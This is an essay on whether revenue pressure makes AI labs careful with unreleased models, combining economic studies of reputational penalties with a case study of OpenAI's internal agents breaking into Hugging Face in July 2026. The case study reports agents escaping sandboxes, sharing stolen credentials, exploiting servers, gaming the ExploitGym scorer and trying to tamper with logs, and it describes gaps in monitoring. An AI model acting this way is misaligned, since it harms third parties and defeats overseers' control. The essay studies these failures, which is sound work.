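# Does Dependence on Consumer Revenue Discipline How AI Labs Treat Unreleased Frontier Models?

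## Unreleased models and how their makers earn money

An unreleased model is an AI model that a company has but outsiders cannot buy or use, whether or not the company plans to release it. Every frontier model, meaning a model near the limit of what AI can currently do, is unreleased at first. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use their strongest models for their own coding and research for weeks or months before customers get them, and some models never go on sale. While a model is unreleased, the company alone decides who may use it, what it may connect to and how closely to monitor it.

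An AI company that depends on its customers' goodwill might guard an unreleased model carefully, because an accident could drive paying users away. But it also needs new products to sell, which might lead it to rush. The strength of each motive depends on what the model can do before its release and on who pays the company.

### From training to release

Developers first pretrain a new model, running thousands of chips for weeks or months while the model learns from a very large dataset to predict text, code and images. Pretraining produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

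Developers then train the model further to answer questions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The tasks often require it to write and run programs, so the model is already acting on computers at this stage. It usually does so inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

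Testing overlaps with training. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and how it behaves when it has a chance to disobey. Most large developers have a frontier safety policy, a set of published rules for testing and safeguarding their most capable models. They report the test results in a system card, which normally comes out on the day of release, and outsiders seldom see the results before then.

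Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model for real work, such as coding, research or security, rather than testing. It can start before testing ends. An engineer may let the model edit the company's code or launch experiments on company computers, which gives it more access than most customers would allow. Release comes last, often to a few chosen customers before the general public. A company can also withhold a model because it seems too dangerous, it costs too much to run, or a better one is nearly ready.

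### Harm before the first sale

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave the early statement of the problem in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Frontier safety policies at the time, and METR's own earlier work, focused on testing models before public release. METR traced this focus to the way consumer goods are tested. Carmakers crash-test cars and toymakers check for choking hazards before a sale because the main danger is to the buyer. METR argued that a powerful AI model can endanger people who never buy it, even while it is still in the developer's own data centre.

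METR described several ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the weights, or the research secrets behind them, and use them to do harm. Employees could misuse a model that only they can access. The model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to machines outside the company's control, and this could begin during training. A test just before release comes too late for any of these. A company can end the risks that come from use by taking a model off the market or forbidding its staff to use it, but somebody can still steal the weights as long as they exist.

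Because of this timing, METR proposed that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it, and at the least test it for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. It also recommended that they secure one model's weights before building a stronger one, monitor internal use, publish the rules they use to make these decisions, and protect whistleblowers who report violations. METR thought testing before release was probably necessary but insufficient. It conceded that secrecy about a model gives some protection against theft.

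METR's essay argued from what could happen and cited no actual accident. Evidence for part of its argument has since emerged. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company disclosed cases in which its model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. METR's essay had touched only loosely on this danger, which arose during testing meant to catch dangerous behaviour.

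These dangers affect a company's income in different ways. Theft of the weights hurts the owner directly, because a competitor may get for free a model that was expensive to train. A company therefore has a selfish reason to prevent theft, but that reason covers only its own loss, not whatever the thief does next. Break-ins at other organisations are third-party harm, meaning harm to people or organisations that do not trade with the firm that caused it. A car buyer who worries about crashes is protecting herself, but a ChatGPT subscriber who leaves over a break-in at another company is either acting on a stranger's behalf or guessing that a careless laboratory also makes a careless product.

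### Who pays

AI companies get money from individual users, business customers and investors. Individual users pay a fixed monthly fee or see advertisements. Each brings in little revenue, and most can leave within minutes. Business customers pay by usage or under contract, and large ones have lawyers and security staff who can question a supplier before signing. Investors fund the company until its sales cover its costs, and they want those sales to grow. Here, consumer revenue means income from individuals' subscriptions and from advertising shown to them, and business revenue means income from organisations.

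Anthropic's figures are the clearest because a company must file a prospectus, called an S-1, before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, more than thirteen times the figure for the same months of 2025. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn took a breakdown from the notes to the accounts for its article *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* ("After reading the prospectus, I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users"). It reports that $13.064 billion came from usage billing and $3.222 billion from subscriptions, or roughly 80% and 20%, compared with 83% and 17% in 2025.

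The 20% overstates what individuals contribute because it includes the Team and Enterprise plans that organisations buy, as well as the personal plans, Claude Pro and Claude Max. Individual subscribers therefore bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, possibly much less, but the prospectus gives no separate figure for each plan. The filing's choice of metrics also suggests that individuals are a minor source of revenue. As Wallstreetcn noted, it gives no count of daily or monthly users and leaves individual subscribers out of its main measure of whether customers spend more over time. It does report the number of customers who spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months, which rose from about 950 at the end of September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later.

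Individuals still matter to Anthropic indirectly. The prospectus describes how software developers and other professionals start using Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to buy it. Anthropic books the computing cost of free accounts under sales and marketing. If many of these people left in disgust, the loss in subscriptions would be small, but the company might lose business sales later. Consumer anger could therefore cost Anthropic more than the subscription figures suggest, though the damage would be hard to measure because contracts that employers never sign don't appear in the accounts.

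Anthropic's business revenue is fairly concentrated. Five customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan, and nearly half of all revenue passed through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. A handful of firms could therefore hurt Anthropic more by leaving than a very large number of subscribers could. Their public complaints, though, have mostly been about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cited a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. It also quoted an executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Such pressure favours low prices and better products, but it gives Anthropic no particular reason to watch its internal models more closely.

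OpenAI earned most of its revenue from consumers at the start of 2026 but probably will not by the end of the year. It is privately held and does not publish full accounts, so the figures for its consumer and business revenue come from executives' statements. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reported that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told a meeting in August that business revenue had passed consumer revenue, months ahead of plan. Revenue was then running at $40 billion a year, and the split had been 60% consumer and 40% business at the start of the year. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that by November the company's president, Greg Brockman, was saying most revenue came from business customers. Business sales have kept growing quickly since, although OpenAI's total revenue fell short of its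 targets late in the year.

Advertising is the newest and smallest source of revenue. OpenAI announced on 31 August that ChatGPT advertisements were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after they started, according to Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026). That was about a fortieth of the company's revenue at the time. But OpenAI has some 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, and it can now sell their attention to advertisers. OpenAI therefore loses a little income when a free user leaves, whereas before it had advertising it may have saved money.

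Other developers depend on consumers differently. Google funds its Gemini models largely from its advertising business, which long predates them, and also sells them by subscription and through its cloud division. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other services, so users who want to protest its AI research by withdrawing their business would have to give up a social network. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, which leaves it answerable to investors but not to customers.

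Investors have different amounts of power at the two main companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual structure. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally appoint and remove a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them. Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. Anthropic will want to raise more, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand.

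OpenAI needs investors more urgently. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, has had trouble closing a $20 billion funding round, and plans to list its shares in 2027.

### What a release date is worth

*Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the 80% share held in that quarter, models six months old or less earned around $1 billion a week.

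Customers waiting for a new model mostly keep paying for the previous one, so it does not follow that each week of extra testing costs $1 billion. The 80% share is also high partly because a company that releases a model every few months and moves its customers to it will always earn most of its money from recent models, even if those customers would have been content with the old ones. The 80% figure does not measure the actual cost of a delay, which is the business lost to competitors in the meantime plus the growth the new model would have brought.

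Some evidence nonetheless suggests that this cost is large. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz considered this weak by Anthropic's standards and attributed it partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. OpenAI's sales were flat in the autumn. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) relayed several reasons for this, including a cool reception for GPT-6.2. Both cases concern the quality of a model rather than simply a late release, but a laboratory that holds back its best model while competitors release theirs also ends up selling a weaker product.

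### Restraint or hurry

The first hypothesis is that dependence on consumer revenue restrains labs. Managers expect that an accident with an unreleased model would become public, that customers would see it as a sign of carelessness, and that enough of them would leave to cause a serious loss of revenue. To prevent this, they strengthen sandboxes, monitor models more closely and slow internal deployment. Each step in this reasoning can fail. The accident may stay secret, or customers may decide that it is irrelevant to the product they use. They may also dislike what happened but stay because the alternatives are worse.

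The second hypothesis is that revenue gives labs a reason to hurry. Labs earn money from their newest models, so each week of testing delays revenue, and managers respond by shortening tests or running them alongside other work. The pressure can also affect models that are nowhere near release, because labs use internal models to help build the next product. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as a plan centred on "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If that reading is right, a cautious rule about internal deployment delays everything the company hopes to sell later.

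In December 2026, Brockman sent OpenAI's staff a memo that fits the second account. Constantin reported that he made near-term revenue the company's most important measure, ahead of weekly users, and told staff to plan six months ahead instead of two years, partly because of the scrutiny that comes with being a public company. The memo was about choosing projects, and Brockman promised to keep some long-term bets, so it doesn't prove that anyone has cut a safety test. But it shows that investors are pressing for speed by demanding revenue, and that individual users count for less than before.

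Three kinds of evidence would support the view that dependence on consumer revenue restrains laboratories. The first is a measurable loss of customers after an accident with an unreleased model. The second is a company tightening its internal rules after such a loss, before any regulator, court or investor had stepped in. The third is that laboratories with a large share of consumer revenue guard their internal models better than laboratories with a small share, when they are similar in size and their models are similarly capable.

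The hurry hypothesis would be stronger if there were evidence that companies cut tests short when a rival released a model or sales fell behind target, or that accidents clustered in the weeks before a launch. Evidence that a developer with nothing to sell was more careful than its commercial rivals would also support it, although such a developer may still have impatient investors.

A delayed release is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic has told investors that demand exceeds its computing power, so it might hold a model back because it could not serve it to everyone. More than one hypothesis may also be partly true. A company could take great care over the version customers will see and much less over the months of work before it. To check for this, one can compare its rules for release with its rules for internal deployment.

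## When customers punish a company and when they do not

Economists have studied for decades whether the fear of losing customers disciplines companies, mostly those tempted to sell shoddy goods. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) works out when this fear keeps a seller honest. It assumes that buyers cannot judge a product's quality until they have paid for it, that no court or regulator enforces a seller's promises, and that managers care only about money and "place no value on honesty per se". Under these assumptions, the only check on a company is the prospect of losing repeat business.

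### Why a company keeps its promises

A company that cheats makes a large profit once, by selling cheap goods at the price of good ones, and then loses its customers. An honest company makes a smaller profit but goes on making it. Call the honest profit in each period H, the one-off profit from cheating G, and the interest rate i. Honesty pays better when

G / (1 + i) < H / i

The left side is today's value of the profit from cheating, which arrives one period from now. The right side is today's value of earning the ordinary profit, H, in every period forever. At an interest rate of 5%, the company stays honest unless cheating would bring in more than 21 times H.

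H includes only what the company earns beyond the costs it could recover by leaving the business. Where many identical sellers compete, that surplus can fall to zero, and a company with nothing to lose will cheat. Klein and Leffler reached this result while assuming that every buyer learns of a bad sale at once. Even with perfect publicity, then, a company stays honest only if buyers pay somewhat more than the goods cost to make. Klein and Leffler likened this premium to "protection money".

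Spending that a company cannot recover increases what it loses if its customers leave. Klein and Leffler treated such spending as a kind of collateral, because a shop sign or an advertising campaign is worthless once the customers have gone. The cost of training an AI model is partly unrecoverable too. The developer can rent its chips to someone else, but a model that customers no longer trust may earn very little.

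The threat of losing customers is also stronger when people buy often, as most AI customers do, and weaker when the company expects to stop selling. If everyone knew which sale would be the last, the company would have no reason to deliver quality in it. Because buyers would foresee this, the company would also have no reason to deliver quality in the sale before, and so on back to the first. Klein and Leffler noted that trust can survive if nobody knows the end date. A lab partly faces this problem if its managers believe that a coming model will soon make today's subscribers unimportant.

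A company that is losing money, as OpenAI is, can still have an incentive to keep its customers, because it hopes to profit from them later. Price competition weakens this incentive by shrinking that future profit. When business customers push AI companies to lower prices, they also reduce how much the companies would lose if those customers left.

MacLeod surveyed research on contracts that courts cannot fully enforce and concluded that how well the prospect of repeat purchases disciplines sellers depends heavily on the good. Klein and Leffler's examples were hamburgers, clothes and the motors of household appliances, all goods whose buyers suffer when the quality is poor. Nobody buys an unreleased model, so carelessness with it does not necessarily make any customer's purchase worse.

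### The calculation for an internal safeguard

Suppose a company is considering a precaution for a model that only its staff can use, such as a stronger sandbox or another month of testing before engineers connect the model to company systems. Klein and Leffler's reasoning needs some adapting here, because the company is weighing the risk of an accident rather than a deliberate fraud. If customers were its only concern, the safeguard would pay when

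q × d × r × V > c + D

Here q is the amount by which the safeguard cuts the probability of an incident, and d is the chance that outsiders learn of an incident and trace it to the company. V is the present value of the profit the company expects from customers, and r is the share of V it loses if an incident is traced to it. The costs are c, the direct cost of the safeguard in staff and computing power, and D, the profit the company loses by delaying a release.

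In this example with invented numbers, a safeguard cuts the probability of an incident by five percentage points, and outsiders are certain to hear of any incident. The company expects $100 billion in profit from its customers and would lose 1% of it, or $1 billion, if outsiders learned of an incident. The safeguard is therefore worth 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million. If it delays a release at a cost of $500 million, a company that thought only about its customers would skip it, even if the safeguard itself were free. If outsiders had only a one-in-five chance of finding out, the safeguard would be worth $10 million. The delay would be justified only if the company expected to lose at least 10% of its customer profit after a discovered incident, or at least 50% if the chance of discovery were one in five.

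The result is different for precautions that don't delay a release. For example, $20 million of extra monitoring is worth buying if outsiders always find out, but not if they find out one time in five. Customer pressure could plausibly persuade a company to pay for better logs and access controls without persuading it to delay a release.

The calculation does not include the harm to victims. If the same incident would do $20 billion of damage to strangers, the safeguard prevents $1 billion of expected damage, twice the cost of the delay, but the company gains nothing from preventing it unless somebody would make it pay for that damage. Regulators, courts, investors and staff can also impose penalties, and managers may not want to hurt anyone, but the inequality includes only the incentive that customers create.

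A company also has some control over d. The more its customers would punish an incident, the more it gains by hiding it, and hiding may cost less than prevention. Companies have been charged with hiding incidents. In 1980, for example, prosecutors indicted FMC for giving the US Environmental Protection Agency false data on how much carbon tetrachloride it had released into a West Virginia river (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine 1999, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*).

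It might seem that a company with more customer revenue must have more reason to install the safeguard, because V is larger. But D is usually larger too, since more sales depend on the next release. Suppose that a delay costs a fixed fraction k of customer value, so that D = kV. Dividing both sides of the inequality by V gives

q × d × r > c/V + k

As V grows, only c/V shrinks. A bigger business can bear the direct cost of the safeguard more easily, but the loss from customers leaving and the cost of waiting stay the same relative to each other. In the invented example, with discovery certain, the expected loss is 0.05% of customer value and the delay costs 0.5%, so the company would skip the safeguard however many customers it had.

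The share of revenue a company loses by delaying a release can depend on its competition. A company with no close rival loses little by waiting, because its customers have nowhere better to go, but for the same reason few of them will leave after an accident. Strong rivals make it easier for both angry and impatient customers to switch. We therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether dependence on revenue makes a company more or less careful, because that depends on how strongly customers react to accidents and how much a delay costs.

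### Customers and investors punish fraud

Economists have tried to measure the reaction, usually with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then measure how far the shares depart from that pattern when bad news comes out. They subtract fines, compensation and other legal costs from the loss in market value. The remainder is their estimate of the reputational penalty, the loss investors expect because customers, suppliers and lenders will offer the company worse terms.

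Karpoff and Lott (1993) applied this method to 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud between 1978 and 1987. According to a later summary by the University of Washington, where Karpoff taught, a company's shares lost an average of $60.8 million in value when the press first reported allegations or investigations of fraud against private parties. Legal costs of all kinds accounted for only 5.5% of the loss, and Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost future sales and higher costs. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Karpoff cited these findings to argue that reputation prevents fraud better than new regulation would.

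Later work on misleading accounts found a similar pattern. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimated that the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. They also estimated that it was over 2.5 times the separate loss that occurred when investors learned that the old accounts had inflated the share price.

A share price reflects what investors expect customers to do, while a study described in the CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014) looked at the customers themselves. It compared 168 fraudulent firms with 168 similar ones, testing whether a firm's large customers ended the relationship after the fraud came to light, bought less from the firm, or accounted for a smaller share of its sales. The CFA Institute interprets the results as showing that fraud is costly for large customers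 as well as for the firm. This finding matters for a company such as Anthropic, which relies on a few large customers. A customer that has built its own products on a supplier's model may stay after an accident because leaving would be expensive.

### Third parties have less power

Fraud harms people who do business with the company, whereas pollution mostly harms third parties. In a 1999 paper, Karpoff and colleagues gave the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream suffer, but they can't punish the company by refusing to buy its plated metal. Its customers can, but they have no direct reason to, because the metal is as good as before.

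Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly tested this reasoning in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% on news of an allegation and 1.58% on news of formal charges.

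Legal costs were large enough to explain these falls in share price. The study documented fines for 148 cases, and legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, compared with an average share loss of 0.62%. When the researchers excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the share loss remained as a possible reputational penalty, but this remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share loss was related to the size of the eventual fine or damages award, not to the type of harm.

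That sample came from a single newspaper and ended before social media, so customers might have become less forgiving since. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) looked for such a change in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*. They replicated the original result, then applied the same method to more recent violations. Share prices fell by less than before, and the average reputational penalty was again insignificant.

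Flammer (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Stock Prices*, seems to contradict this. She studied environmental news about all publicly traded American companies from 1980 to 2009 and found that shares rose after reports of responsible behaviour and fell significantly after reports of irresponsible behaviour. In the published version, Flammer (2013) argued that good environmental conduct gives a company new competitive resources. Some of the rise could come from customers who value that conduct. But a fall after a toxic release is not by itself evidence of a reputational penalty, since investors also expect fines and cleanup costs. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly also found significant falls, and attributed most of them to legal penalties.

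The most direct comparison comes from British finance. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used an unusual feature of British enforcement. Before about 2011, regulators generally kept an investigation secret until they reached a decision, then announced the offence and the penalty together. Private lawsuits rarely followed, so investors learned nearly everything on one day, whereas news of an American case can emerge over several years.

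The researchers began with 341 enforcement announcements between January 2001 and January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They kept 40 after removing cases in which news had leaked, the compensation was uncertain, the company had changed owners or other news had come out at the same time. They separated harm to customers or investors from harm to third parties, and measured share prices from the day before the announcement to the day after.

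| Average, as a share of company value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Change left after fines and compensation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The small gains after harm to third parties were not statistically significant, so they are not evidence that investors welcomed the news. Larger fines do not explain why companies that harmed customers or investors lost more, since fines were on average higher for harm to third parties. Armour and colleagues also considered whether the losses reflected profits that companies would give up by ending a lucrative practice. They found no difference in losses between offences that had clearly raised profits and those that had not.

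The estimate for third parties is imprecise, however. With only 14 cases, its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so a true loss of 1%, the figure in the invented example, could easily go undetected. Seven of the 14 cases were failures to report transactions properly, and customers who ignore a reporting failure might still react to something more alarming. For harm to customers and investors, Armour and colleagues cite a large study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) that found smaller reputational losses than earlier work, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

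The environmental and financial studies together suggest that outsiders have to rely mainly on the law for protection. A VoxEU column on the British results recommended much larger penalties for harm to third parties than for harm to customers and investors. The law may still protect outsiders poorly. In the 1999 environmental paper, which covered 283 violations, the average fine or damages award was $9.43 million but the median was $600,000. Karpoff and colleagues found that the kind of violation and the size of the company explained little of the variation.

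Judging by these studies, customers punish companies least for incidents that harm a third party, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. But event studies measure punishment after an incident, not the care that managers took beforehand. Their samples contain only companies that got into trouble despite the threat of losing customers, so they miss the companies that the threat kept out of trouble.

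### Effort moves towards what buyers can see

Customers also influence which risks a company works on. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a theoretical paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains why. When workers have several tasks and their employer pays for results only on the ones it can measure, they spend more time on those and neglect the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may drill pupils for the test and spend less time on curiosity or creative thinking. If the neglected work is important enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though it weakens the incentive to raise scores.

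An AI company's customers are in a similar position to that employer. They can see the price, the speed and the quality of the answers. They notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or an agent deletes their files. They can't see how well the company isolates an unreleased model or whether anyone reads the monitoring logs. Customers reward what they can see, which may draw engineers away from isolation and monitoring.

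Invented numbers can again illustrate how large the difference in the inequality might be. Suppose a team of engineers could cut the risk of a serious failure by five percentage points, either in the product on sale or in an internal model. Customers always discover a product failure, and it costs the company 3% of its $100 billion in customer value. The team's work on the product is worth $150 million. Customers have a one in five chance of discovering an internal failure, which would then cost the company 1%, so the same work there is worth $10 million. A company guided only by its customers would put the team on the product, and it would have even more reason to do so if product failures cost it more.

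The argument depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same people and computing power. Some safety work serves both. Training a model not to break out of its sandbox reduces the danger during internal use and also improves the product, and a monitoring tool built for customers may also work on internal models. In such cases, customers who demand a safe product also make internal use safer. Their demands do not affect precautions that matter only before release, such as limits on which company systems an unfinished model may access.

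More disclosure would help, but it can also lead a company to neglect what it doesn't disclose. If a company publishes test results in a system card at release, customers can compare them, which gives the company a reason to improve them. It may then put more effort into those tests than into managing the model during the months of internal use before release.

### One brand for every model

However, customers may learn something about a company's product from an accident with an internal model. The same company makes both the released and unreleased models, often with the same staff and training methods, and an internal model may be released the following month. If an internal model escapes its sandbox and attacks another organisation, a customer that lets the company's agents work on its own computers has reason to worry and may leave to protect itself, even though the accident harmed someone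 else.

Klein and Leffler made the original version of this argument about companies that sell several products. If buyers respond to one bad product by avoiding the whole range, the company risks all its sales whenever it cheats on any item. The whole brand is then collateral for each product, which they suggested may be one reason companies in unrelated businesses merge. With a shared brand, V in the inequality includes the profit from every product the company sells, even when the accident involves a model it never intended to sell.

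In Klein and Leffler's version, a customer has bought something bad from the company. Customers can't have that experience with an unreleased model, so they have to judge the company from news about an event elsewhere. Cohen (1992), cited in the 1999 paper on pollution, made a similar argument, suggesting that evidence of a company discharging waste or falsifying documents might make customers doubt the safety or quality of its products. But the later environmental studies found no significant reputational penalty on average, even though polluters also have brands.

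AI may be different because an accident can reveal more about the product. A chemical spill may reveal little about the chemicals a company sells, but an AI agent that ignores its limits inside the laboratory might do the same in a customer's office. The accident matters more if the model's own behaviour caused it, because it is then evidence about the model's successors. If an engineer left a network connection open, customers who run the model on their own systems learn less. Outsiders often need the company's own account to identify the cause.

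Customers may also react to a break-in in ways that do not discipline the laboratory. Some could take it as evidence that the model is powerful and become more eager to buy it. Others could conclude that all advanced AI is dangerous. Klein and Leffler noted that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a poor product, they lose trust in the whole industry. The same would happen if customers knew which laboratory was at fault but assumed that its rivals were no better. The careless laboratory would then bear only part of the loss, and customers who still wanted an AI system would have little reason to switch.

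Self-protection is probably a stronger motive for business customers than for individuals. A bank that gives AI agents access to its records could suffer badly from a similar failure, so it has good reason to ask the supplier what has changed. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals has much less at risk and less reason to study the details. Individuals sometimes act on behalf of strangers, as in the boycotts of Dow Chemical and General Electric over their weapons work, but they have to care about the victims and believe that leaving will help. The shared-brand argument therefore supports discipline by customers in general more than discipline by consumers.

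## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with little human direction, and nobody at OpenAI had told these agents to attack another company. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. The case therefore shows how a company with more than a billion users handled a risk that those users could not see and that mostly threatened people other than them.

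### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden answer. The results help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from attacking software and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet.

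The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but customers used it with its normal safeguards. OpenAI (2026) at first called the prototype a "pre-release model" and a week later described it as internal-only and never intended for release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Customers want both qualities in a commercial agent, so work towards future products may have contributed to the danger even though the prototype was not a product.

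OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs of trouble to training runs in May. The sandboxes gave agents access to an internal service for installing software. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and over the following weeks agents turned the service into a message board. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. In late June they gained administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

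A day later, agents were on the internet again. Some of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents began searching other companies' systems for answers. On 10 July, one of them found publicly visible login credentials for Hugging Face accounts and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

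METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, investigated how the agents had behaved, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unauthorised communication between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. The effort was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

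Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the copy of their report on beSpacific (2026). They concentrated on that week in July. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier weeks, when its staff could still have stopped the agents.

### How the break-in became public

Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish, but it did not name the system's owner.

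On 17 July OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not know that its own agents were responsible. Any customer might ask this after a supplier is broken into, and in this case the customer pressure fell on Hugging Face, the victim of the attack.

Activity on OpenAI's network set off the company's own alarm on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. Agents gained administrator control of a research cluster on that network the same day. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. Hugging Face then told them it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its part in the attack the next day.

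OpenAI admitted responsibility quickly once it knew. It also had little chance of hiding its role, because Hugging Face already held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. Outsiders were likely to trace the incident to OpenAI because Hugging Face is a skilled technology company and published what it found, whereas a victim with weaker security might never have noticed the break-in.

Other activity became public only in September, when Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI's technical report describes agents using exposed Hugging Face accounts that month during unrelated work, and OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack.

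### The warning signs and the missing monitors

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a more serious alarm on 5 July, the leaders of the response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

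OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals. The decision in June to let the run continue could reflect a shortage of time or a belief that the agents were merely cheating on a test, which AI models often do.

OpenAI also admitted that its internal tests lacked many of the protections it gives customers. Those protections include standing instructions for agents and automatic reviewers that can block dangerous actions. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls.

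Part of this difference was unavoidable, because a test of how well a model can attack software is useless if the model refuses to try. But OpenAI could have monitored the agents without spoiling the test. Its monitoring programs read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, and alert staff to signs of trouble. OpenAI already used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that the monitors it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

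The gap partly fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument, since OpenAI had protected customers well against the failures they would notice. But it had also invested in monitoring its staff's coding agents, which customers cannot see either, so customers' limited view is at most part of the explanation. The computing overhead of monitoring may be another part. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

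### Staff warnings and the release schedule

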